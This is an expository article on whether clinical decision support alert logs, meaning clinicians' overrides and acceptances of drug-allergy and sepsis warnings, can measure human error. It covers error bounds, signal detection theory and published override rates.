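# Override and Acceptance Logs from Clinical Decision Support as Evidence of Human Error

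## What alert systems record and what counts as a human error

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, predictions or recommendations during care. It usually runs inside the electronic health record, which hospital staff use to write notes, order drugs and read test results. Each message is called an alert, and the record system stores the clinician's response, most often as an acceptance or an override. These logs are large, easy to query and drawn from real work. They appeal to risk analysts, who estimate how often people fail at a task but seldom have counts from the field. However, the logs rarely show whether a response was correct.

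### Two alerts, from trigger to log entry

In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) analysed 101,492 drug-allergy alerts shown to prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023. Suppose a patient's allergy list contains morphine and a doctor orders codeine. The software compares the new drug with the list. An identical drug would be a "definite" match, but codeine is a "probable" match because it shares a drug class with morphine. A "possible" match is looser and links drugs in the same allergen group, such as the diuretic furosemide and the antibiotic Bactrim. Any of these matches halts the order. The doctor then either agrees with the warning or overrides it and picks a reason from a menu, such as "Interaction noted, will take precautions". After an override, the order goes through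 and the log records the alert, the response and the reason.

The entry does not show whether codeine was dangerous for this patient. For better evidence, Masud and colleagues searched the hospital's separate records of drug administration. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug that set off the warning, and in 52% the patient had received it after someone had entered the allergy. Earlier doses suggest, but do not prove, that a patient tolerates a drug. The log entry can be the same whether the doctor considered those doses or clicked from habit. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect such alerts and select a meaningless reason, such as the default.

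The second alert warns of sepsis, a dysregulated response to infection that damages organs and needs early treatment. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) describe COMPOSER, a neural network that two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began using in December 2022. Every hour, the software collects a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications, and calculates a score for the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. It writes the score and the main contributing factors to a flowsheet in the health record. If the score is above a threshold, an alert appears, but only when a nurse next opens the chart.

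The nurse can choose "No infection suspected", "Sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "Will notify MD immediately". If the nurse leaves the chart without choosing, the system records "no acknowledgement". The alert cannot return for eight hours after "No infection suspected", or for twelve hours after either of the other choices, so a nurse who changes their mind an hour later has no new alert in which to record it. "Will notify MD immediately" records only what the nurse intends to do. The nurse may speak to the physician in person, outside the system, and the physician may disagree. Boussina and colleagues had to match the nurses' choices with the times when patients received antibiotics to find out whether treatment followed.

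### What the fields hold and what they omit

Most alert logs contain some version of the same fields, though their meaning shifts with the alert.

| Field | Drug-allergy alert | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the order triggers a match | When the nurse opens the chart |
| Rule or model | Type of match, drug and allergen | Risk score above the threshold |
| User | Prescriber | Nurse |
| Response | Accepted or overridden | One of three choices, or "no acknowledgement" |
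| Selected reason | Menu choice after an override | No separate field; the choice doubles as the reason |
| Resulting order | The drug order, if it goes ahead | None; tests and antibiotics appear elsewhere in the record |

Even the data that alert systems do record can be misleading or incomplete. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (2023) covers an emergency department where alerts fire before the doctor confirms the order. If the doctor heeds a warning and withdraws the drug, the alert has no order attached, and any substitute the doctor then prescribes appears in the data as an unrelated order. The reason field is also often empty. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022), clinicians at two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode.

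Alert logs also have no field for what the clinician knew. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used a machine-learning sepsis tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Several stressed what they learn from looking at and talking to the patient, and one emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". Logs also omit what staff did away from the screen, such as making a phone call or observing the patient more closely.

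The most serious problem is that the logs don't record whether the advice was right. For sepsis, this is hard to establish even afterwards. Boussina and colleagues classed patients as septic only if they had signs of organ dysfunction and staff had drawn a blood culture and given intravenous antibiotics for at least four days. That is a reasonable way to find sepsis in records, but it depends partly on what clinicians did. If a nurse dismissed a correct alert and nobody treated the patient, the patient might not meet the definition, and the alert would then look like a false alarm.

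### Overrides, acceptances and acknowledgements

An override is a logged response in which the clinician proceeds without following the alert's advice, and an acceptance is one in which the clinician appears to follow it. An acknowledgement is a recorded click or selected reason, which shows that someone responded but not that anyone followed the advice.

The response menus in real systems fit these definitions only loosely. All three of COMPOSER's choices are acknowledgements. "No infection suspected" comes close to an override and "Will notify MD immediately" to an acceptance, but a nurse who selects "Sepsis treatment/workup in progress" agrees with the software and does nothing new. TREWS asks physicians and other providers to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives, and a pause is neither an acceptance nor an override. Researchers therefore have to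 decide how to classify such responses. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026), a study of prompts for preventive and chronic care, counts a response only if the provider took some clinical action, such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis. Acknowledgements, deferrals and dismissals all count as no response. Opening an order set counts as an action, however, so a provider who opened one and ordered nothing would still count as having responded.

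How an alert reaches the clinician affects what the log can record. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, describe interruptive alerts as windows that the user must acknowledge before continuing. These guarantee a log entry, though the user may only be clearing the screen. A passive alert sits on a flowsheet or dashboard for clinicians to consult when they wish. If it asks for no response, the log looks the same whether a doctor read the alert and disagreed or never looked at it.

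Whether an override is an error also depends on what triggers the alert. A rule-based alert fires when a patient's data meet fixed conditions. Before TREWS, the hospital that Henry and colleagues studied used a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for systemic inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. The researchers could not compare its accuracy with that of TREWS because they lacked records of its alerts. A predictive score estimates risk, and someone has to decide how high the risk must be to trigger an alert. The COMPOSER team set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier work, 20.1% of alerts at that threshold were correct. The team accepted about four false alarms for each true one to miss fewer patients, so a nurse who selects "No infection suspected" will often be right.

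### Errors divided by opportunities

Human reliability analysis is a family of engineering methods that estimate how often people fail at a task and what raises or lowers that rate. Much of it was developed around nuclear power. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, define a human error as an action outside the limits that a system can tolerate, with "no connotation of blame or fault". An operator who departs from a procedure, sincerely believing another way is better, has still made an error if the action falls outside those limits. A doctor who confidently overrides a correct warning is in a similar position. An error also need not cause harm. Spilling coffee on the control-room floor but missing the control panel is what they call a "no-cost error", which is worth counting because another spill could hit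 the panel. An action can also be an error because it comes too late.

The basic measure is the human error probability:

human error probability = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

A study of maintenance in German nuclear plants found one error in 490 operations of a circuit breaker under normal conditions and one in 33 when workers connected a cable between an external test facility and a control cabinet. Both figures appear in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

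Swain and Guttmann considered counts of this kind the most useful information an analyst can have, but such counts remain scarce. Xing and colleagues note that researchers worldwide have developed about fifty methods of human reliability analysis, while a lack of data has limited the empirical basis of the estimates. Ideally, they write, the errors and the opportunities would come from the same context, with repeated measurements across varied staff and many types of task, but "such ideal data do not exist". Analysts instead use simulator sessions, laboratory experiments, records from other industries and expert judgement. Data collection continues. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission released the final report, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, in January 2025 and followed it in July with a human error handbook and a verification of the data.

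Studies of accident reports can rank the causes of error, but as Xing and colleagues point out, they do not report how many times people performed the task, so the denominator is missing. An alert log seems to provide one, although which alerts belong in it depends on the type of error. Each entry records an occasion on which an identifiable clinician faced a defined choice about a real patient, and no one has to admit a mistake for it to be recorded. But the log alone does not show which choices were errors, because an override is an error only if the advice was correct, and an acceptance is an error only if the advice was incorrect.

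### Judging the alert and the response separately

To count errors, then, someone has to judge the advice as well as the response. Allison McCoy and colleagues built this separation into a framework that they published in 2012 for interruptive medication alerts. Expert reviewers read the patient's record and decide whether the alert was appropriate to display, and then, as a distinct question, whether the clinician responded appropriately. The framework can thus tell a justified override from a failure to act on a sound warning. In its simplest form the separation gives four cells:

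| | Clinician accepts | Clinician overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | Correct acceptance (*a*) | Wrong override (*b*) |
| Advice incorrect | Wrong acceptance (*c*) | Correct override (*d*) |
| Total in the log | *a* + *c* | *b* + *d* |

McCoy's team tried the framework on alerts about medications for patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. According to HealthExec's report on the *JAMIA* paper, reviewers judged 391 of 487 alerts appropriate to display and 96 inappropriate. Clinicians at first overrode 400 alerts. At most 96 of those were inappropriate, so clinicians overrode at least 304 that the reviewers thought worth showing. Yet the reviewers faulted only 82 responses of any kind. An alert can deserve a clinician's attention even when continuing the drug is the best course, so "advice correct" in the table has to mean that following the advice was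 right for that patient at that time, not merely that the alert was worth displaying.

The same figures show that a logged override may not be the clinician's final decision. Clinicians changed or stopped the drug within 24 hours in 228 of the 487 cases. Only 87 alerts were not initially overridden, so at least 141 of those changes came after a response that counted as an override. Among drugs that clinicians changed before the patient left hospital, the median delay was 13 hours. Whether a change after 13 hours is a success or an error because it came too late depends on how quickly the drug can do harm, and reviewers will not always agree about that. McCoy's reviewers agreed on 85% of the alerts and 78% of the responses.

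Few researchers have filled in the whole table. *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* (McCoy, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) found that most evaluations had considered only whether overrides were justified, which leaves wrong acceptances uncounted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) later judged both the alerts and the responses in a passive medication system. Without such a review, a hospital has only the totals in the bottom row, *a* + *c* acceptances and *b* + *d* overrides. The log does not count the errors, *b* and *c*, separately.

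## What override and acceptance totals can and cannot prove

Override and acceptance totals in an alert log can set upper and lower limits on the number of errors only if the number of correct alerts is also known. Even then, the limits are often far apart. They follow from arithmetic alone, so they apply equally to drug warnings and sepsis scores, and a larger log does not bring them closer together.

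### Limits from the override rate and alert precision

Let *r* be the override rate, meaning overrides as a share of all alerts, and let *q* be the alert precision, the share of alerts that are correct. If *b* now stands for wrong overrides as a share of all alerts, subtraction fills the other cells:

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | *q* − *b* | *b* | *q* |
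| Advice incorrect | 1 − *r* − *q* + *b* | *r* − *b* | 1 − *q* |
| Total | 1 − *r* | *r* | 1 |

No cell can fall below zero. So *b* cannot exceed either *q* or *r*, and the wrong-acceptance cell means that *b* cannot be less than *r* + *q* − 1. Therefore:

max(0, *r* + *q* − 1) ≤ wrong overrides ≤ min(*r*, *q*)

Adding wrong overrides to wrong acceptances gives a total of 1 − *r* − *q* + 2*b*. Substituting the lowest and highest possible values of *b* gives:

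|*r* + *q* − 1| ≤ all errors ≤ 1 − |*r* − *q*|

These are examples of Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which limit how far two yes-or-no measures can overlap when an analyst knows only the total for each.

Consider an invented ward where the software shows 1,000 alerts, 100 of them correct, and clinicians override 900. Wrong overrides can number anywhere from 0 to 100, and all errors from 0 to 200. Three very different groups of clinicians would leave the same totals:

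| Clinicians' behaviour | Correct alerts overridden | Incorrect alerts accepted | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heed every correct alert | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Override 90% at random | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Heed no correct alert | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A risk analyst would count the 100 correct alerts as the opportunities for a wrong override. The totals don't show how many of those alerts clinicians overrode, so the human error probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. The probability of a wrong acceptance is at most 11%, because clinicians had 900 opportunities to accept incorrect advice and accepted only 100 alerts in total.

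Totals can prove that some overrides were wrong only when clinicians override more alerts than were incorrect. For example, if 900 of 1,000 alerts were incorrect and clinicians overrode 950, at least 50 of those overrides were wrong. But if half of all alerts are correct and clinicians override half of all alerts, the totals are consistent with any error rate from 0 to 100%.

If nobody knows the precision, the override rate is consistent with any error rate. An analyst could mark any share of the log's entries as errors by supposing that the advice was correct in each marked override and incorrect in each marked acceptance, and the opposite for the unmarked entries. The log contains nothing to contradict this. Anyone who reads a 90% override rate as a 90% error rate is assuming that every alert was correct, because the lower and upper limits on all errors both equal *r* only when *q* is 1.

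Precision also depends on what counts as a correct alert. Kordek (2013), in *Alert Fatigue by Other Names*, put this question to an interest group and received more than a dozen answers. One respondent suggested the Dutch national database of drug interactions as a formal standard, but warned that such standards fall short of a gold standard in practice. Another proposed asking whether the information would have justified someone knocking on the door of the examination room. An alert for a trivial interaction listed in the database would be correct by the first standard but not by the second. The same log can therefore have a precision near 100% under one definition and a few per cent under another, and the limits on error change with it. Park and colleagues, whose reviewers looked for clinical relevance, found it in only 7.3% of the alerts they sampled.

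### When overriding is the better choice

A clinician who cannot be sure whether an alert is right has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let *B* be the benefit of heeding a correct alert rather than overriding it, such as an allergic reaction avoided. Let *C* be the cost of heeding an incorrect one, such as a delay or a less effective drug. If *p* is the chance that this alert is right, accepting it is worthwhile on average when *p* × *B* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

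accept only if *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that clinicians in the invented ward have no information beyond the alerts, so each alert has a 10% chance of being right. If heeding a correct alert does four times as much good as heeding an incorrect one does harm, they should heed an alert only when its chance of being right is above 20%, so they should override all 1,000. Human reliability analysis would count the 100 wrong overrides as errors, even though no other policy would have served the patients better on average.

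If the benefit of a correct acceptance is 19 times the harm, *C*, of a wrong one, the threshold falls to 5% and clinicians should accept every alert. That produces 900 wrong acceptances, nine times as many errors as overriding every alert. But the wrong acceptances would do harm of 900*C*, while 100 wrong overrides would forfeit benefits worth 1,900*C*. Counting errors alone would therefore favour overriding every alert, which is the worse policy.

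*p* varies from patient to patient. A doctor who knows that a patient has taken codeine safely for years can judge an allergy warning far less likely to be right than the average allergy warning. A high override rate therefore does not show that clinicians have stopped paying attention. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* describes alert fatigue as the widely accepted explanation for high override rates, but notes that overrides are often justified. Fatigue and careful judgement can produce the same total, and both may contribute to it in the same hospital.

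### How override rates change while skill stays the same

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two situations apart from their willingness to say yes. Sorkin and Woods applied it in 1985 to systems in which a person monitors a machine that monitors a process, and Kordek extended this to clinical alerts. In this account, the clinician weighs the available evidence on whether an alert is correct. That evidence tends to be stronger for correct alerts than for incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the groups' average strength of evidence, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, *d*′. A clinician with more skill or better information has a larger *d*′.

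The clinician also needs a criterion, the strength of evidence above which they accept. If the evidence follows a normal curve for each group, centred on 0 for incorrect alerts and on *d*′ for correct ones, the criterion with the best average outcome is:

criterion = *d*′ ÷ 2 + (1 ÷ *d*′) × ln[(1 − *q*)*C* ÷ (*qB*)]

The criterion rises as alerts become less precise or as heeding a wrong one becomes more costly. The following invented figures keep *d*′ at 1.5 throughout and show what a clinician using the best criterion would do with 1,000 alerts:

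| Alert precision | Benefit *B* compared with cost *C* | Overrides | Wrong overrides | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 500 | 113 | 113 |
| 10% | Equal | 964 | 76 | 12 |
| 10% | Nine times as large | 719 | 23 | 204 |

The override rate moves from 50% to 96% with no change in skill. The clinician with the most overrides makes the fewest errors overall, 88 compared with about 227 in each of the other two cases, but also overrides 76 of the 100 correct alerts, compared with 23% in the other cases. Whether this is good performance depends on whether the two kinds of mistake matter equally.

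An alert's precision can fall even if the software hasn't changed. When the condition it looks for becomes rarer, a larger share of its alarms are false. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, Sorkin and Woods showed that a person working with an alarm may outperform a person working alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. If a hospital extends an alert to healthier patients, overrides could rise simply because more of the alarms are false.

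*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar separation for people who receive advice from AI. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but in the best cases. Any shortfall against that ideal is "discrimination loss", the loss from following advice in the wrong cases. "Reliance loss" comes from following it too often or too seldom overall. In the invented ward, the clinicians who heed every correct alert and those who heed none have the same acceptance rate, so the whole difference between them is discrimination loss.

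To use this framework, Guo and colleagues need to know what the person would have decided without advice. Logs of drug-order alerts partly show this, because the doctor chose the drug before the warning appeared. A sepsis log usually has no such record. A nurse who selects "Will notify MD immediately" may have been about to call the doctor anyway.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Laboratory studies suggest that people adjust to precision, though often not by following the threshold. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none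 of them.

Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, someone who answers a random 25% is right 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. The person who matches also misses three-quarters of the true alarms. In the invented ward, matching would mean accepting a random 10% of alerts. This would produce 900 overrides, the same number as perfect judgement, but 180 errors.

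*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system checked containers of the finished product while participants worked on other tasks. In every condition, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and falsely flagged 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, from 10% to 90% only by changing how many containers were faulty. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was correct. By the second block of trials, those with 10% precision were acting on about 16% of alarms, and those with 70% or 90% precision were acting on almost all of them.

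The averages resembled probability matching, but the individual results did not. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. A department's override rate could likewise be an average of very different habits.

In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against accurate data, which took about eight seconds away from their other work. Manzey and colleagues found that, at 10% precision, participants checked most alarms and made the right decision 98% of the time. By the limits derived above, a 2% error rate means they acted on between 8% and 12% of alarms. Participants who could not check had acted on 16%, and because they were guessing, they would have been right only about 77% of the time. A log that recorded only "accepted" and "overridden" would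 show similar override rates for the two groups, roughly 90% and 84%.

Making the check slower had little effect, but giving participants a third task changed how they responded. Three of the twelve people whose alarms were correct 10% of the time then ignored more than 90% of alarms, even though they could check them. The participants were students handling simulated containers, so the percentages do not transfer to a hospital. But the experiments show that similar override rates can come from checking or from guessing, and that workload can shift people from one to the other.

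### What differences between clinicians can prove

A log can establish a minimum error rate without anyone judging the alerts if clinicians override at different rates in comparable cases. Suppose each case has one right response, and one clinician overrides 70% of alerts while another overrides 90%. If overriding was right in a share *t* of each clinician's cases, the first clinician's error rate is at least the difference between 70% and *t*, and the second's is at least the difference between 90% and *t*. These differences add up to at least 20 percentage points whatever *t* is, so the clinicians' average error rate is at least 10%.

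The gap is not enough to tell who made the errors or what kind they were. If overriding was right in 70% of cases, the first clinician may have made no errors, while the second wrongly overrode in some cases. If it was right in 90%, the second may have made no errors, and the first wrongly accepted in some cases. Both could also have erred far more than the minimum. For example, if overriding was right in only 20% of cases, the first clinician was wrong in at least 50% of cases and the second in at least 70%.

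*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) calculates this kind of limit for judges, whose decisions are also easy to count but hard to mark as right or wrong. When many judges decide equal numbers of cases, the average error is lowest if the correct rate of favourable decisions equals the median judge's rate. Fischman applied the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 cases, one granted 2% of claims and another granted 89%. If every claim had one correct outcome, the judges decided at least 20% of the claims wrongly.

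The true figure may be much higher than this minimum, because two people with similar rates can still disagree about individual cases. In Fischman's data on the US Supreme Court, Ruth Bader Ginsburg voted in the liberal direction 62% of the time and Clarence Thomas 29%. Those rates alone would allow them to disagree in 33% to 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, used information from several stages of decision-making and found disagreement in at least 17% of appeals, which was 150% larger than the estimate from existing methods.

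*Probability Contracts* (2026) tested a similar minimum where the correct answers were known. Language models gave two estimates of the same probability, so their average error had to be at least half the gap between the estimates. This minimum was only 11–52% of the actual average error, depending on the configuration. One configuration had a larger average gap than another (0.194 compared with 0.063), yet its error was smaller. A department whose clinicians override at similar rates therefore may not be more accurate than one where the rates differ.

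The assumption that cases are comparable is hard to meet in a hospital. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, analysed 102,887 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. Residents overrode 64.2% of their alerts and faculty physicians 55.9%. If the two groups had faced comparable cases, their average error rate would have been at least 4%. But override rates also varied with the patient's complaint, from 49.4% for nausea or vomiting to 86.4% for lacerations. Shifting just over a fifth of a doctor's alerts from nausea or vomiting to lacerations would produce the gap between residents and faculty.

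When Yoo and colleagues adjusted for complaint, severity, specialty, type of alert and type of drug, the odds that a faculty physician would override an alert barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.73 times those for a resident. A simple difference in recorded patient mix is therefore a less likely explanation. But faculty received only 1,691 of the alerts, and the orders they entered themselves may have been unusual in ways the data do not capture.

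*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports a more extreme case. The alerts warn about common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain drugs. Clinicians overrode 4% of them in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. That gap would imply an average error rate of at least 26% across the two departments if their cases were comparable, but they may not have been. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and, by subtraction, about 4% for everyone else. If most rheumatology patients had taken them before and most emergency patients had not, that difference could explain the entire gap.

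Random assignment would solve much of this problem. Fischman compared judges within a single court and year because cases were randomly assigned only within a court and period. Hospital analysts could compare doctors on the same rota who receive the same type of alert. But a drug alert appears only after a doctor orders a drug, so doctors partly select their own cases. A doctor who avoids risky combinations will receive fewer warnings, perhaps only when the combination is justified. Sepsis alerts are less affected because the software scores patients whether or not the responding nurse has ordered anything.

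The other assumption, that every case has one right response, is often false too. Continuing a drug with closer monitoring and switching to another may both be reasonable. The share of cases in which either response is acceptable has to be subtracted from the gap between override rates. For clinicians who override 70% and 90%, the minimum average error falls from 10% to 5% if either response is acceptable in one case in ten, and to zero if it is in one in five. McCoy's reviewers differed on more than a fifth of responses. Some of those differences were probably reviewer mistakes, but a gap of 20 points is still too small to rule out legitimate differences in judgement.

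Small samples can also exaggerate the differences between clinicians. Two clinicians who both tend to override 80% of alerts would typically differ by about six percentage points by chance if each received 50 alerts. Fischman warns that estimates of the minimum are usually too high for this reason, especially when many people have similar rates. Comparing the highest and lowest of several dozen clinicians makes the overestimate larger.

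### Patients who never triggered an alert

The totals also leave out cases where the software should have alerted but didn't. If it misses a dangerous drug combination or a patient with sepsis, the alert log contains no record of the miss or of what the clinician did without a warning. At COMPOSER's threshold, about 20 of every 100 patients with sepsis would trigger no alert. The override rate would be the same whether staff recognised all 20 without help or missed every one because they took the lack of an alert as reassurance.

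Alarm researchers use "compliance" for acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for not acting when it does not. Manzey and colleagues could measure both because they recorded every container, including those that triggered no alarm. In one condition of the first experiment, participants intervened on fewer than 10% of the unflagged containers, although 28% of those containers were faulty. This was reasonable, since participants could not check the containers and most unflagged ones were not faulty.

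Participants who could check the containers checked almost none of the unflagged ones when 2% of those were faulty, but about 40% when 7% were faulty. With a third task to perform, participants in the 7% condition checked only about 9%. If busy clinicians behave similarly, they will rely most on the absence of an alert when they have the least time to notice what the software missed, and an alert log will not show this.

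Hospitals also decide which alerts appear. Kordek reports that a colleague asked what to call the silence when a hospital has downgraded a drug interaction so that its warning no longer fires, or is shown to only some staff. Suppose the invented ward switches off a rule that produced 400 of its 1,000 alerts, all of them overridden and ten of them correct. Precision rises from 10% to 15%, and the override rate falls from 90% to 83%. Both figures look better, and clinicians may well benefit from fewer interruptions. But the log no longer includes the ten patients who would have had a correct warning. To find them, an analyst would have to start with a list of all patients who received the drugs and look for those who came to harm or needed a change of treatment.

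## Counts of overrides and the reasons clinicians enter

Published override rates range from about a fifth of alerts to nearly all of them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts with rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, and other counts fall both below and above that range. Clinicians behave differently between hospitals, but much of the variation comes from what each hospital counts as an alert and as an override.

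### Published override rates

Four large counts show how much the settings and definitions vary. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers the two Riyadh hospitals. Another count comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, whose alert system Thomas, Kim and colleagues at MIT analysed for hazards in *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems*. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) studied 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined pop-ups at the Mayo Clinic in the US, other than drug-interaction and drug-allergy warnings.

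| Setting | Alerts | Override rate | What counts as an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh, June 2015 to December 2017 | 4,446,730 medication alerts | 95.2% (4,231,743 alerts) | Continuing without cancelling or changing the order |
| US Veterans Affairs | About 10 million in 30 days | 85.1% in one report, 92% in another | In the 92% figure, even clicking "OK" on a purely informative alert |
| Seoul, July 2016 to December 2017 | 2,706,395 medication alerts | 61.9% | Leaving the order as it was |
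| Mayo Clinic, January to June 2023 | 3,732,682 interruptive alerts | About 95% for the eleven most overridden alerts, 75% for the rest | Neither accepting nor acknowledging the alert |

Two recent meta-analyses pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts only. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 articles and found an average override rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found 79.8% (73.0% to 86.7%). These intervals express uncertainty about the average across studies. The range that a single hospital should expect is much wider, since the individual studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues pooled ran from 55.4% to 95.7%. In the 2024 analysis, *I*², the share of the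 variation between studies that goes beyond chance, was 100%. A risk analyst therefore has little reason to expect either average to match the rate on a particular ward.

Override rates vary even more for some types of alert. Poly and colleagues found rates of 82% to 97% for dose warnings, but about 2% to 87% for warnings about drugs that may be unsuitable for older patients. Rates can also vary within a country. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* covers 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode only 22% in the emergency room, 26% on the wards and 29% in outpatient clinics. The most common alerts in that sample concerned maximum single doses and severe drug interactions, whereas in Riyadh four alerts in five warned of a duplicate drug.

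Researchers also find high override rates when they watch prescribers instead of relying on logs. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, followed prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts.

### How definitions change the count

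Many alerts only give information and offer a single "OK" button. According to a remark quoted by Thomas and colleagues, the 92% figure for Veterans Affairs includes clicks on that button as overrides, even though the clinician had nothing to accept or reject. No one at the department is responsible for calculating a rate for the alerts that call for action. The Mayo Clinic, however, does not count an acknowledged alert as an override.

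Suppose a hospital shows 1,000 alerts, of which 300 offer only "OK", and clinicians override 420 of the other 700. The same responses give an override rate of 72% under the Veterans Affairs rule, 42% under the Mayo Clinic's rule, and 60% if the 300 informative alerts are left out.

The choice of alert types can affect the override rate as much. Becker's Hospital Review reported that clinicians at a 793-bed US hospital overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Poly and colleagues list what appears to be the same study at 46.2%, the lowest rate in their review. Their entry includes three other alert types, which recommend a different drug based on the patient's age, kidney function, or the hospital's list of preferred medicines.

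A few rules can also account for most of a total. Duplicate-drug warnings made up 79.8% of the alerts in Riyadh, partly because of how doctors there have to enter some orders. To prescribe nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, a doctor combines tablets of different strengths, and the software may treat each additional strength as a duplicate. One sensible prescription can add several overrides to the log. The duplicate warnings did not raise the overall override rate, which was 95.2% with them and would have been 96.9% without them.

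The Riyadh total doesn't show how doctors treated rarer alerts. They overrode 49.3% of the 1,455 "new drug allergy" alerts but only 21 of the 1,116 "stop order" alerts (1.9%). Override rates for the same category can also differ between sites. In a US outpatient study that HealthExec reported, clinicians overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts, of which 33.1% were duplicate-drug warnings. According to Poly and colleagues, clinicians in that study overrode only 28.6% of the duplicate warnings, compared with 94.7% in Riyadh. Without those warnings, the US override rate would be about 65%.

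At the Mayo Clinic, eleven of roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. The most overridden alert prompted physicians to verify the medicines a patient had been taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times, and users took no action in 299,523 cases. The clinic's expert panel told Al Wahsh and colleagues that the alert fires when a physician opens the medication list before the pharmacist has finished with it. Another alert reminded nurses about transfusion records that they could not complete during the encounter. Such overrides show that a prompt was badly timed, and few involve a clinical judgement that could be right or wrong. Staff at Veterans Affairs likewise attributed much of the 85.1% to a few rules, several of which serve business processes.

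Repeated alerts also inflate the override count. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) studied an alert at a Singapore hospital campus that asked doctors to reconsider a urinary catheter left in for an extended period. If a doctor dismissed the alert, it came back every time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. Over 20 months it appeared 66,049 times for 1,874 patients, and doctors dismissed it 91.2% of the time. The other 8.8% amounts to about three responses per patient, so every patient could have received a documented decision. If a doctor dismisses the alert ten times and then orders removal, the log shows a 91% override rate even though the doctor completed the task, perhaps late. For a human error probability, the opportunities for error would be the decisions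 due about each catheter, since one decision can generate dozens of alerts.

### Orders that doctors cancelled and entered again

A log can also miss overrides. If a doctor deletes an order after a warning and then enters the same order again, a simple log may record that the doctor heeded the alert. Park and colleagues looked for these repeat orders in the emergency department of the Seoul hospital that Cha and colleagues had studied. They counted an override if the doctor left the order unchanged or if the same patient received an identical prescription within 48 hours.

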